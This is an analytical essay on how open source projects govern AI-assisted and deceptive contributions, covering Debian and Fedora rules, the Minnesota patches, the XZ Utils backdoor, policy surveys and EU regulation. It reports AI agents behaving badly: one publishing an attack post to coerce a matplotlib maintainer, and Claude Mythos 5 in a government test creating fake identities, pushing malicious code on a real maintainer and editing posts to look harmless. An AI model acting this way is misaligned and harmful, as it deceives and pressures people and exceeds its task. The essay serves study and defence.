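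The volunteers also asked about programs that download a model on first use. One reply called this "iffy", and another suggested asking the user before the download, as Fedora already did for a debugging tool. This small opt-in rule wouldn't require a definition of AI.

### What the rules leave unchecked

Debian's guidelines protect the freedom to study and change software, Fedora's draft opt-in rule would have required users' consent, and both projects' contribution policies hold a person accountable for contributions. A model can still fail badly while satisfying all of these rules.

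Suppose Howdy came with free training data, stayed off until the user enabled it and had a responsible maintainer, but accepted one stranger in 1,000, a rate invented for this example. In an office of 200 other people, the chance that at least one of them could unlock a given laptop would be about 18%. Neither Debian's guidelines nor Fedora's policy would require the maintainer to disclose that rate, or to say whether a photograph of the user could unlock the laptop.

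Access to the training data would help developers fix some failures. They could search it for planted examples, or find that it contained too few faces of a certain kind, and then retrain the model. But they would first have to notice the problem, which takes testing. Tesseract can be safe enough for most uses without its training data, because a person can usually see when it has misread a word.

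Zhou's early drafts came closest to dealing with this. The "Sourceless" class depended on how much harm a model could do, and the rule on critical tasks would have required developers to discuss a face-login program before packaging it. Proposal A left out both ideas because Zhou had limited it to what counts as free. LLVM's reviewers could accept a model they didn't understand because ordinary code kept its mistakes from making programs incorrect. A distributor could ask for something similar, such as a measured error rate and a description of what the program does when the model is wrong.

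Both distributions can still fix or remove a package after users report a serious bug. This works reasonably well when a program crashes, but when a face-login program lets in the wrong person, the owner sees no error message to report.

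## Deceptive contributions: Minnesota, XZ Utils and an AI agent

Most projects wrote their AI rules with careless contributors in mind. Rules that rely on a contributor's word do little to stop someone who means to deceive, because that person will sign whatever the project asks. Open source projects had dealt with deceptive contributors before language models could write a useful patch, and in 2026 AI agents began using some of the same tactics.

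### The Minnesota patches

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent the Linux kernel patches that seemed to fix small bugs but would have introduced new ones. They wanted to know whether reviewers would notice and didn't ask the kernel's developers first. According to an LWN report reposted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, they sent five patches from two fake accounts. One was an ordinary fix sent from the wrong account by mistake. Another was valid because its planted bug didn't work. The other three contained real bugs, and maintainers rejected all three, though not always because of the bug.

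This is only weak evidence that kernel review catches planted bugs. Reviewers who accept half of such patches would still reject three in a row one time in eight, and a patch rejected for a reason other than its planted bug might have been accepted after a revision.

The experiment became a scandal in April 2021, when poor patches from another project at the university reached the kernel's mailing lists. Greg Kroah-Hartman thought the researchers had resumed the experiment. He asked developers to stop accepting patches from the university and began reverting those already in the kernel. Two days later, the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board said the recent patches appeared to have been submitted in good faith.

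Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reported that the board and other volunteers then had to re-review 435 commits. They judged 349 correct and found that 39 needed fixing. Later commits had already fixed another 25. Of the remaining 22, one was removed at its author's request, and the rest either no longer mattered or predated the research group. None of the deliberately buggy code had reached the mainline, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

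About 15% of the commits were faulty, apparently by accident. A planted bug can look just like an accidental one, so reviewers can do little about malice except check more carefully for mistakes.

The sign-off lines and email addresses in the kernel's history made the audit possible, but they didn't identify every university contributor. In the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the department apologised again and pointed out that the board had missed a visiting student, who had sent four patches from a Gmail account. The audit had this gap even though the people it covered were by then cooperating.

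*The TAB report on the UMN affair* recommended an internal review process for patches before they go to the kernel, and a best-practices document that the board would write with researchers. The kernel's *Researcher Guidelines* followed in 2022. They let researchers study public code and emails freely, but require consent from developers before any experiment on them. They also ask people who find bugs with a research tool to explain how they found each bug, what effect it has and how they tested the fix. First-time contributors are advised to have someone experienced check a patch privately before they post it.

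These are good rules for honest researchers, and the kernel's 2026 procedure for AI-found bugs calls for much of the same information. But a real attacker would not ask for consent, and the guidelines gave reviewers no new way to detect one.

### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on almost every Linux system. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby when, in late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan started sending him useful patches. The following spring, accounts with almost no other history complained on the project's mailing list that work was going too slowly and urged Collin to hand over the project to someone with more time. He explained that he had long-term mental health problems and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By 2023 Jia Tan was a co-maintainer and was publishing releases.

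In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version with a hidden back door that could have let an attacker take control of certain machines over the internet. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found it about five weeks later, after noticing that remote logins on a test machine took roughly half a second too long. The new version had reached test releases of Debian and Fedora but not their stable ones. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or who ran the accounts that had pressured Collin.

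By then Jia Tan was one of the two people who reviewed changes, so no review norm blocked the malicious ones. Some of the malicious material also appeared only in the release archive, the packaged copy of the source code that distributions download, so even a careful reader of the public repository would not have seen all of it.

Distributions withdrew the release within days, and some packagers began building XZ Utils from the repository instead of the archive. The attacker was targeting OpenSSH, a remote login program that had been exposed to XZ's code through an extra library. The OpenSSH developers made it easier for distributions to do without that library.

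The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, realised that it had received similar approaches from little-known people who wanted to become maintainers. In April 2024 it and the Open Source Security Foundation published a list of warning signs, including false urgency and strangers who vouch for one another.

Much less changed in how small projects choose their maintainers. Many still depend on one or two volunteers, who can give anyone the right to publish releases without checking that person's identity. The warning signs may help a maintainer resist pressure, but they don't give an exhausted maintainer the kind of help that Jia Tan appeared to offer for two years.

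### An agent's attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent with the GitHub account crabby-rathbun submitted a pull request with a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The agent had picked an issue labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because the issue was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer. The agent then published a blog post that named Shambaugh and accused him of prejudice.

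The project's rule kept the pull request closed. The agent had made little effort to pass as a person, so Shambaugh didn't have to prove that it was an AI. However, a maintainer who applies such a rule may now face a personal attack that takes its sender almost no effort. The news site Ars Technica made matters worse by covering the story with quotes that an AI had invented. The site later admitted this, as Shambaugh noted in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

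The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously and called the agent a social experiment. Shambaugh reported that the operator had switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see all of the agent's activity, and had left it running for six days after the attack. Anthropic (2026) called the case "a real-world warning sign" and described the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision.

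A human-in-the-loop rule such as LLVM's would forbid an agent like this one. But these rules work by holding a person responsible, and for days nobody knew who that person was.

### The attack during a British government test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data on a practice network. It had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking and left the models connected to the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

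In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open source project that had nothing to do with the test. It looked up the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes it as writing to the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair."

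The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who also suspected it opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

The test was partly to blame, because in a number of runs its instructions wrongly told the agent that the intended solution was off limits. That doesn't fully explain the attacks, since the agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. Constantin quotes the company as calling the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

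Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas" invented for the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation to test how much this mattered. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier work. They added to this summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 replays. When asked separately, it often answered that attacking would harm a real person.

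The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated should worry open source projects, because it treated ordinary features of a project as signs of a staged target. The most common reason, which appeared in 90% of answers, was that the repository contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Another, in 49%, was that the maintainer's profile or project page invited feedback or contributions.

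Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, although Astra usually wrote in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Anthropic's later models tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs or fewer, but they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, so the improvement may not carry over to real projects.

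Judging by its reasoning, Mythos 5 failed to complete attacks mainly because of practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an email or GitHub account. Newer models mostly gave up because the attack was harmful or outside the task. Practical barriers may therefore protect a project from a model like Mythos 5 better than written rules do, at least until the model finds a way around the barriers.

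The institute stopped giving agents internet access by default in its cyber tests and began building monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen. It also worked with GitHub to remove what the agent left behind and notify the users it contacted. Willison, a Python developer, wrote "It happened again," referring to similar incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed. There is no sign that Linux, Python, Rust or LLVM changed its review rules because of the test.

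### Norms that do not depend on honesty

A dishonest contributor can falsify a Developer Certificate of Origin sign-off and leave out an "Assisted-by" tag, because both are the contributor's own statements. Other norms let someone else check the work or the person.

| Norm | Minnesota patches | XZ Utils | July 2026 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | The researchers used false names | Nobody has traced the name | A fake account could sign |
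| AI disclosure | Not relevant | Not relevant | The agent was posing as several people |
| Reproducible builds | No help, since the bugs were in the source | Little help without a check of the release archive | No help, since the malicious code was in the patch |
| Second reviewer | Another chance to spot the bugs | Probably useful, but the project had nobody to spare | Useful, since an outsider also grew suspicious |
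| Proof of identity | Would have exposed the fake accounts | An obstacle, though perhaps not to a well-funded attacker | Would have blocked the fake accounts |

Reproducible builds, which let outsiders check that a program comes from its published source, offer limited help in these cases. Anyone who rebuilt XZ Utils from the release archive would have got the same back door. Comparing the archive with the public repository would have shown a difference, but release archives routinely contained extra generated files, so the difference would not have looked suspicious. Reproducible builds are a better defence against someone who breaks into the computer that compiles a program.

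A second reviewer doesn't need to trust the contributor. If two reviewers each have a 60% chance of catching a planted flaw and work independently, together they will catch 84% of them. The gain shrinks if the second reviewer skims the patch because the first has approved it. Reviewers are also projects' scarcest resource, as shown by Lorenzo Stoakes's decision to cut back his kernel reviewing.

The second reviewer must also be a real and separate person. Collin faced a group of accounts that all pushed for the same thing, and Mythos 5 tried to create such a group for itself. The IETF's rough consensus offers some protection against fake supporters, because messages of support that add no new information don't count, whether their senders are real or fake. A project that counts thumbs-up reactions or friendly comments lacks this protection unless it counts only people it already knows. Rough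 consensus is more exposed to fake objectors, because a single good objection can hold up a decision whoever raises it.

Proof of identity would have made all three deceptions harder. Debian already comes close to requiring it, since prospective developers need existing developers to sign their cryptographic key, normally after checking an identity document in person. The kernel long required a real name on every sign-off, a rule the Minnesota researchers ignored in 2020, but relaxed this to a "known identity" in 2023. Bitcoin could hardly require proof of identity, because several of its contributors, like its founder, use pseudonyms. Identity checks would also deter people with good reasons to hide their names, and would not stop a developer who turns hostile later.

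Trusting a contributor is also no protection if an attacker takes over their account. Cloudsmith (2026) describes attackers using stolen maintainer credentials to publish malicious packages with valid signatures and records of origin. A valid signature shows which key signed a package, but not who used the key or whether the code is safe. Google Cloud reports that a group known as TeamPCP compromised a wave of open source packages between February and May 2026.

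Checking someone's identity probably takes the least work if a project does it just before letting them publish releases, because few people reach that point. Newcomers could still send a first patch under any name, but Jia Tan would have had to pass the check before releasing anything. The check would not have stopped the Minnesota patches or the July pull request, which came from accounts with no special rights. Stopping those still depended on a maintainer reading the code and rejecting it.

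## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table sets out who could accept or block each rule, what the project wrote down, whether people followed it and what happened next. The last two columns show whether a reviewer can check compliance and who does the extra work or takes the risk.

| Case | Who could accept or block it | What the project wrote | Did people follow it? | What happened next | Can a reviewer check? | Who bears the cost |
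|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF security section | RFC Editor, later the steering group | A required section in every RFC | 99% have one, but quality varies | In force after 33 years | Presence easily, quality with effort | Authors and volunteer reviewers |
| QEMU's AI ban | QEMU's maintainers | Decline known or suspected AI code | Unknown | In force in October 2026 | Only when the signs are obvious | Contributors who want to use AI |
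| Kernel disclosure tag | Corbet and Torvalds, and in practice every maintainer | "Should" in one guide, a requirement in another | About 10% of patches had the tag | Dropped after about ten months | No | Contributors who disclosed |
| Kernel staging ban | Greg Kroah-Hartman | A mailing list announcement | Unknown | In force since August 2026 | Partly | Newcomers who rely on AI |
| AI rule for BIPs | Anyone with a good unanswered objection | A ban on AI text and a duty to disclose | Never took effect | Deleted after seven weeks | Not reliably | Authors |
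| Python's free-threading and JIT | Steering Council | Conditions, some with numbers | Free-threading passed, the JIT did not | One is supported, the other is to go | Mostly, with benchmarks | The features' developers and library authors |
| Python's AI guidelines | Editors of the developer's guide | Review and explain your work | No figures | In force | By asking questions | Contributors and reviewers |
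| Rust's main repository | Five teams | Disclosure, tests and a willing reviewer | No figures | In force, with no project-wide policy | Everything except honesty | Contributors and reviewers |
| LLVM's learned optimiser | Code reviewers | Optional, with ordinary code enforcing correctness | Yes, by design | In LLVM, but little used | Yes | Its developers |
| LLVM's human-in-the-loop rule | Area teams and project council | Read AI output before requesting review | No figures | In force | By asking questions | Contributors and reviewers |
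| Debian's rule on models | A vote of developers | No model in main without free training data | Never took effect | Withdrawn before the vote | Often not | Packagers and users |
| Debian's AI contributions | A vote of developers | Responsible use, with disclosure encouraged | No figures | In force | Partly | Contributors |
| Fedora's AI contributions | Fedora's council | Accountability and limited disclosure | No figures | In force | Partly | Contributors |
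| Minnesota and XZ Utils | Maintainers | Sign-offs and ordinary review | The deceivers did not | Audits and new guidance | Only by checking the code or the person | Maintainers and users |

### Patterns and exceptions

Rules tend to last if a reviewer can see from the submission whether the author complied. Anyone can spot a missing security section, but an AI-assisted patch without a disclosure tag looks the same as one written by hand. QEMU's ban fits this pattern worst, since reviewers can detect only careless violations, yet it has survived several attempts to relax it. Corbet could show that the kernel's rule was failing by counting its tags, but nobody can count the undisclosed AI-written code sent to QEMU, so the ban can stay in place whether or not people obey it.

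Rules also did better when the people applying them had chosen them. Kroah-Hartman enforces his own ban in staging, while Jakub Kicinski deleted a kernel-wide tag he had never wanted. The AI rule for BIPs is the exception. Jon Atack, one of the editors who would have applied it, wrote it, but people who would never have to screen submissions could still object.

Most of the rules put work on the person who wants a change accepted. Debian's developers chose this approach in August, and Smith (2026), in *Debian's AI Vote Bets on Accountability Instead of a Ban*, suggested that it may be far more practical than policing who used which tool. Such a rule is easier to write, though a reviewer still has to find out whether the contributor did the work. Rust's main repository fits this pattern least well, since both the author and the reviewer must commit to fully understanding AI-written code.

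A body with clear authority usually decides faster. Fedora's council took about a month, and Debian's voters took six months. Rust is the exception, because it has a Leadership Council but still has no project-wide policy.

Projects asked for measurements when reviewing risky features, but mostly for promises when reviewing AI-assisted contributions. Python's council wanted benchmark results, and LLVM's developers could measure the size of a finished program. Debian's debate about models fits this pattern least well, because it was about access to training data and hardly addressed how often a model fails.

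All of these are large or well-known projects that argue in public, so small ones may behave differently.

### What other projects have written

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, searched the contribution guides of the 1,000 most-starred active repositories on GitHub for terms such as "LLM" and read the matches by hand. They also looked for separate AI policy files. They found 118 AI policies in May 2026, of which 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51% required disclosure and 74% required a human in the loop. They found no policy in the other 882 repositories, so most popular projects apparently had no written AI rule.

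A larger study followed in September. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, covered 2,000 repositories and 36 other well-known projects and organisations. Of the 281 policies they found, 83% permitted or encouraged AI in code, 15% forbade it and 49% required disclosure. They saw no sign of a move towards restriction, since the earlier figure for permission was 78%. But the two figures aren't really comparable, because the sample had changed and the earlier study had grouped projects that merely discouraged AI with those that banned it.

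Many of these projects are stricter about AI-written discussion than about AI-written code. About 28% of the policies forbid AI-written comments or discussion, twice as many as allow them. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) finds a similar pattern in bug reports. NumPy, SciPy and several other projects accept AI-written code if the contributor discloses it, but not AI-written bug descriptions. Robles and German's explanation is that tests can catch wrong code, while an invented bug looks real until somebody tries to reproduce it.

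The September study includes a Bitcoin Core policy that discouraged pull requests opened or driven by autonomous agents. In May, the contributor willcl-ark had argued in the pull request *doc* (2026) that writing down the project's expectations would help newcomers. Bitcoin Core's maintainers can close a pull request, so they could adopt an AI rule for their own code even after the BIP process had dropped one.

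Surveys that start from a list of known policies find higher rates of adoption. RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* counts 87 organisations, of which 72 (83%) have a formal policy, compared with about 12% of popular repositories. RedMonk, an industry analyst firm, searched for policies and added more as readers sent them in, and it acknowledges that it has "definitely" missed some. Its list is useful for finding policies but not for estimating how common they are.

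The choice of list also affects how strict projects appear. Robles and German combined the 118 policies from May with a volunteer-compiled list of 106 projects. In the set of popular repositories, 69% allowed AI, while 36% of the projects on the volunteers' list prohibited it.

Robles and German also recorded why 42 projects banned AI. Of these, 34 cited the load on maintainers, 33 code quality, 24 copyright, eight ethics, and three security. QEMU's reliance on copyright is therefore unusual. Most of these projects, like Gentoo, would still have a reason for their bans if a court settled the copyright question.

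### Three approaches and twelve strategies

Yang and colleagues were interested in how projects reason about AI. They screened the 800 most-starred GitHub repositories, found 37 with explicit rules, and followed links from those to another 30 projects and organisations. They sorted the resulting 67 cases into three orientations:

- **Prohibitionist** (14 cases). The project considers AI-made work too risky to enter review at all, usually because of its origin or licence. QEMU and NetBSD are examples.
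- **Boundary-and-accountability** (40 cases). AI-made work may enter, but only under special conditions such as disclosure, testing or a named person who answers for it.
- **Quality-first** (13 cases). The project applies the same standards whatever tool the contributor used. The maintainers of curl, for instance, hold contributors to the same licensing and quality duties with or without AI.

The last two orientations are hard to tell apart, and 23 cases mixed more than one orientation. The test for separating the two was whether a project had added conditions specifically for AI. By that test, LLVM and Fedora belong to the middle orientation, and the Linux kernel moved closer to the third when it dropped its tag.

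Yang and colleagues also identified 12 strategies, which projects combine in different ways. The examples below come from their study.

| Purpose | Strategy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control what comes in | Exclude some AI-made work | QEMU declines AI-generated code |
| | Require disclosure | Spec Kit, a toolkit for AI-assisted coding, wants it in the pull request or issue |
| | Make contributors check licences | mpv, a video player, holds the submitter responsible |
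| Restore responsibility | Hold a person accountable | CloudNativePG, a database tool, never accepts "The AI generated it" as an answer |
| | Ask for evidence | Kornia, an image-processing library, wants test logs |
| | Give instructions to AI tools | JabRef, a reference manager, tells agents not to write entire pull requests |
| Protect reviewers | Limit the scope of changes | PyTorch wants an agreed issue first |
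| | Limit the queue | Jaeger, a monitoring tool, caps newcomers' open pull requests |
| | Impose sanctions | pandas, a data library, may ban repeat offenders |
| | Guard security reports | llama.cpp, which runs language models, wants a working demonstration |
| Change the surroundings | Move or close a channel | tldraw, a drawing tool, stopped taking outside pull requests |
| | Change the rewards | curl stopped paying for bug reports |

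Of the boundary-and-accountability projects, which allow AI use, 43% still excluded some kinds of AI-made work, such as pull requests generated entirely by a model.

The last strategy removes a reason to submit junk, so reviewers don't have to detect who used AI. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (Li, Chase and colleagues, 2026) reports that curl had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019. The share of valid reports then fell from above 15% to below 5%, and curl ended the payments in January 2026. With that drop, maintainers went from reading fewer than seven reports for each real bug to reading more than 20. The drawback of ending payments is that honest researchers also lose their reward.

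### The Node.js pull request

Many of these strategies are meant for careless strangers, but the 19,000-line pull request at Node.js came from an experienced contributor, Matteo Collina. He submitted it in January 2026 to add a virtual file system, which lets programs load files from memory instead of a disk. He disclosed that he had used "a significant amount of Claude Code tokens" and wrote that he had reviewed all the changes himself. According to heise online's *Should AI implement core features in critical software?*, he concentrated on the design and the review, and left repetitive code, tests and documentation to the model.

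In March another longtime contributor, Fedor Indutny, started a petition, *No AI code in Node.js Core*, asking the committee to vote against allowing AI-assisted development and to refuse AI-written rewrites of the project's core. The OpenJS Foundation had obtained a legal opinion that AI-assisted changes don't violate the Developer Certificate of Origin, but the petitioners considered the legal question only a small part of the issue. They objected to how AI companies obtain training data and feared that newcomers would learn less. They also argued that reviewers should be able to reproduce generated code without paying for a model.

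The argument about reproducing the code is probably the weakest, because a reviewer needs to understand the code and gains little by generating it again. The size of the pull request is a bigger problem, since someone who reads 300 lines an hour would need 63 hours to read 19,000 lines once. Node Weekly (2026) summarised a Reddit discussion as largely in favour of AI but against pull requests of more than 10,000 lines.

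Collina had disclosed his use of AI, read the output and put his name to it, as most permissive policies require. Those policies make contributors responsible for their work but don't limit how much they can submit. LLVM's "golden rule" would at least make reviewers ask whether the feature is worth their time.

### Written rules and actual practice

The surveys count projects' written rules and can't show whether contributors follow them. Li and colleagues looked at pull requests from January to September 2026 in eight mainstream projects whose submission forms all ask about AI use. In the median project, 4.56% of pull requests disclosed AI use. The share that involved AI is unknown, but if it was 30%, only about 15% of those pull requests disclosed it.

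In 11 quantum computing projects, the median share of pull requests that disclosed AI use was 0.43%, but only three of the projects ask contributors whether they used it. In a separate survey of people who use or write quantum software, 715 of 917 said they used AI for quantum tasks. Much of that work never becomes a contribution, but the share of pull requests involving AI is very likely higher than the share disclosing it.

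Popular repositories aren't typical either. The median repository in the May study had 40,000 stars and 373 contributors, while XZ Utils had two maintainers when one of them planted the back door. Small projects may handle AI case by case and never write a policy. The surveys also rely heavily on GitHub, whereas the Linux kernel and QEMU review patches on mailing lists.

The results also go out of date quickly. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 files devoted to AI policy and found that projects had created 84 in 2026 and already revised about half. The kernel's attribution rule, which they quote as an example of a permissive policy, has since been deleted.

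### The Cyber Resilience Act

The projects chose all these rules themselves, but governments can set standards for products that contain the projects' code. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847), which entered into force on 10 December 2024, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Under the adopted text, its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and most of its other provisions from 11 December 2027.

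The heaviest duties fall on manufacturers, which include companies that sell software under their own name. A manufacturer must

- assess the security risks of its product and design it accordingly
- ship it without known exploitable vulnerabilities
- keep a list of the software components inside it
- check the outside components it uses, including free ones
- fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years.

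If attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in the product, the manufacturer must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about it, send details within 72 hours, and report fully within 14 days of having a fix. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act also created a category with lighter obligations, the open source software steward, for organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to open source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. They must also cooperate with the authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they are involved in development, but they can't be fined for breaches.

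A volunteer who publishes software without any commercial activity has none of these duties. Lasse Collin would have had no duties under the Act for XZ Utils, but a company that sold a product containing it would have been responsible for that product's security. The Act does not distinguish between human-written and model-written code.

### Project policies and AI regulation

The EU's AI Act mainly binds organisations that supply or use AI systems. It is poorly suited to somebody who submits an AI-written patch, though it may matter to a project that ships a model. Osborne (2025) explains in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* that the Act has some exemptions for open source. inno3's *Open Source and AI* objects that the limits of these exemptions reflect a narrow view of what open source means for AI.

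*Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compares six organisations' contribution policies with the AI Act, the voluntary risk framework from the US standards institute NIST, and two international standards. It scores each policy from 0 to 5 on disclosure, responsibility, human oversight, licensing, enforcement and maintainers' workload. Out of 30 points, LLVM got 20, matplotlib and the OpenInfra Foundation 18 each, SymPy 12, the Apache Software Foundation 10 and the Linux Foundation 7. Policies that cover more of these areas get higher totals, so a foundation that deliberately leaves most rules to its projects scores badly.

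Manita and Amari argue that LLVM's policy goes further than the AI Act on oversight. Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, while LLVM expects contributors to answer questions about their work. Manita and Amari add that contributors must do so without referring back to the AI, but the passage they quote doesn't include that condition. The passage also uses the word "should", which in a volunteer project's policy is much weaker than a legal duty.

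None of the six policies has a plan for containing or reversing the harm from a bad contribution, though NIST's framework calls for ways to contain harm and a Berkeley supplement on AI agents includes systematically reversing an agent's actions. When an agent submitted patches to both matplotlib and SymPy in February 2026, people had to clean up by hand. SymPy's policy assumed that a person was operating the AI, and a proposal to cover autonomous agents was closed without being adopted.

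In Manita and Amari's six cases, neither the policies nor the official frameworks limit how much work reaches reviewers. They call this gap universal, but elsewhere in open source, Jaeger caps the queue for new contributors and Rust's main repository can pause AI-written submissions.

The scores are best read as a rough guide. Independent coders still need to repeat the scoring, as noted in the paper, and Manita, who co-wrote it, also wrote the proposal that SymPy didn't adopt. The paper also lists CPython as having no AI policy in February 2026, although the project's developer's guide had a page on the subject.

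### How outside duties reach volunteers

Unpaid maintainers mostly encounter these laws through companies and foundations. A manufacturer that has to check its components may ask a project how it handles vulnerabilities or who reviews its code. A foundation acting as a steward may write a security policy and expect its projects to use it. Companies can also assign employees to the work, as many already do for the Linux kernel. Bitcoin has no formal decision body, so it is less clear who would relay such a request.

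The Cyber Resilience Act also requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to report it to whoever maintains the component, and to share the code of any fix it has developed. The kernel has a similar procedure for AI-found bugs, in which reporters are expected to include a fix. The Act's requirement could still add to maintainers' work, because a project used in 500 products might receive many reports of the same bug.

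Some companies are paying for part of this work. *Socket Joins New OpenJS Program to Fund Node.js Security Work* (Gooding, 2026) announced that the security company Socket would help fund vulnerability research, maintainers' fixes and security releases for Node.js. Projects without such sponsors can decline extra requests, because the licence gives a manufacturer the code but no claim on the maintainer's time. The manufacturer then has to fix the component itself, pay somebody to do it, or stop using it.
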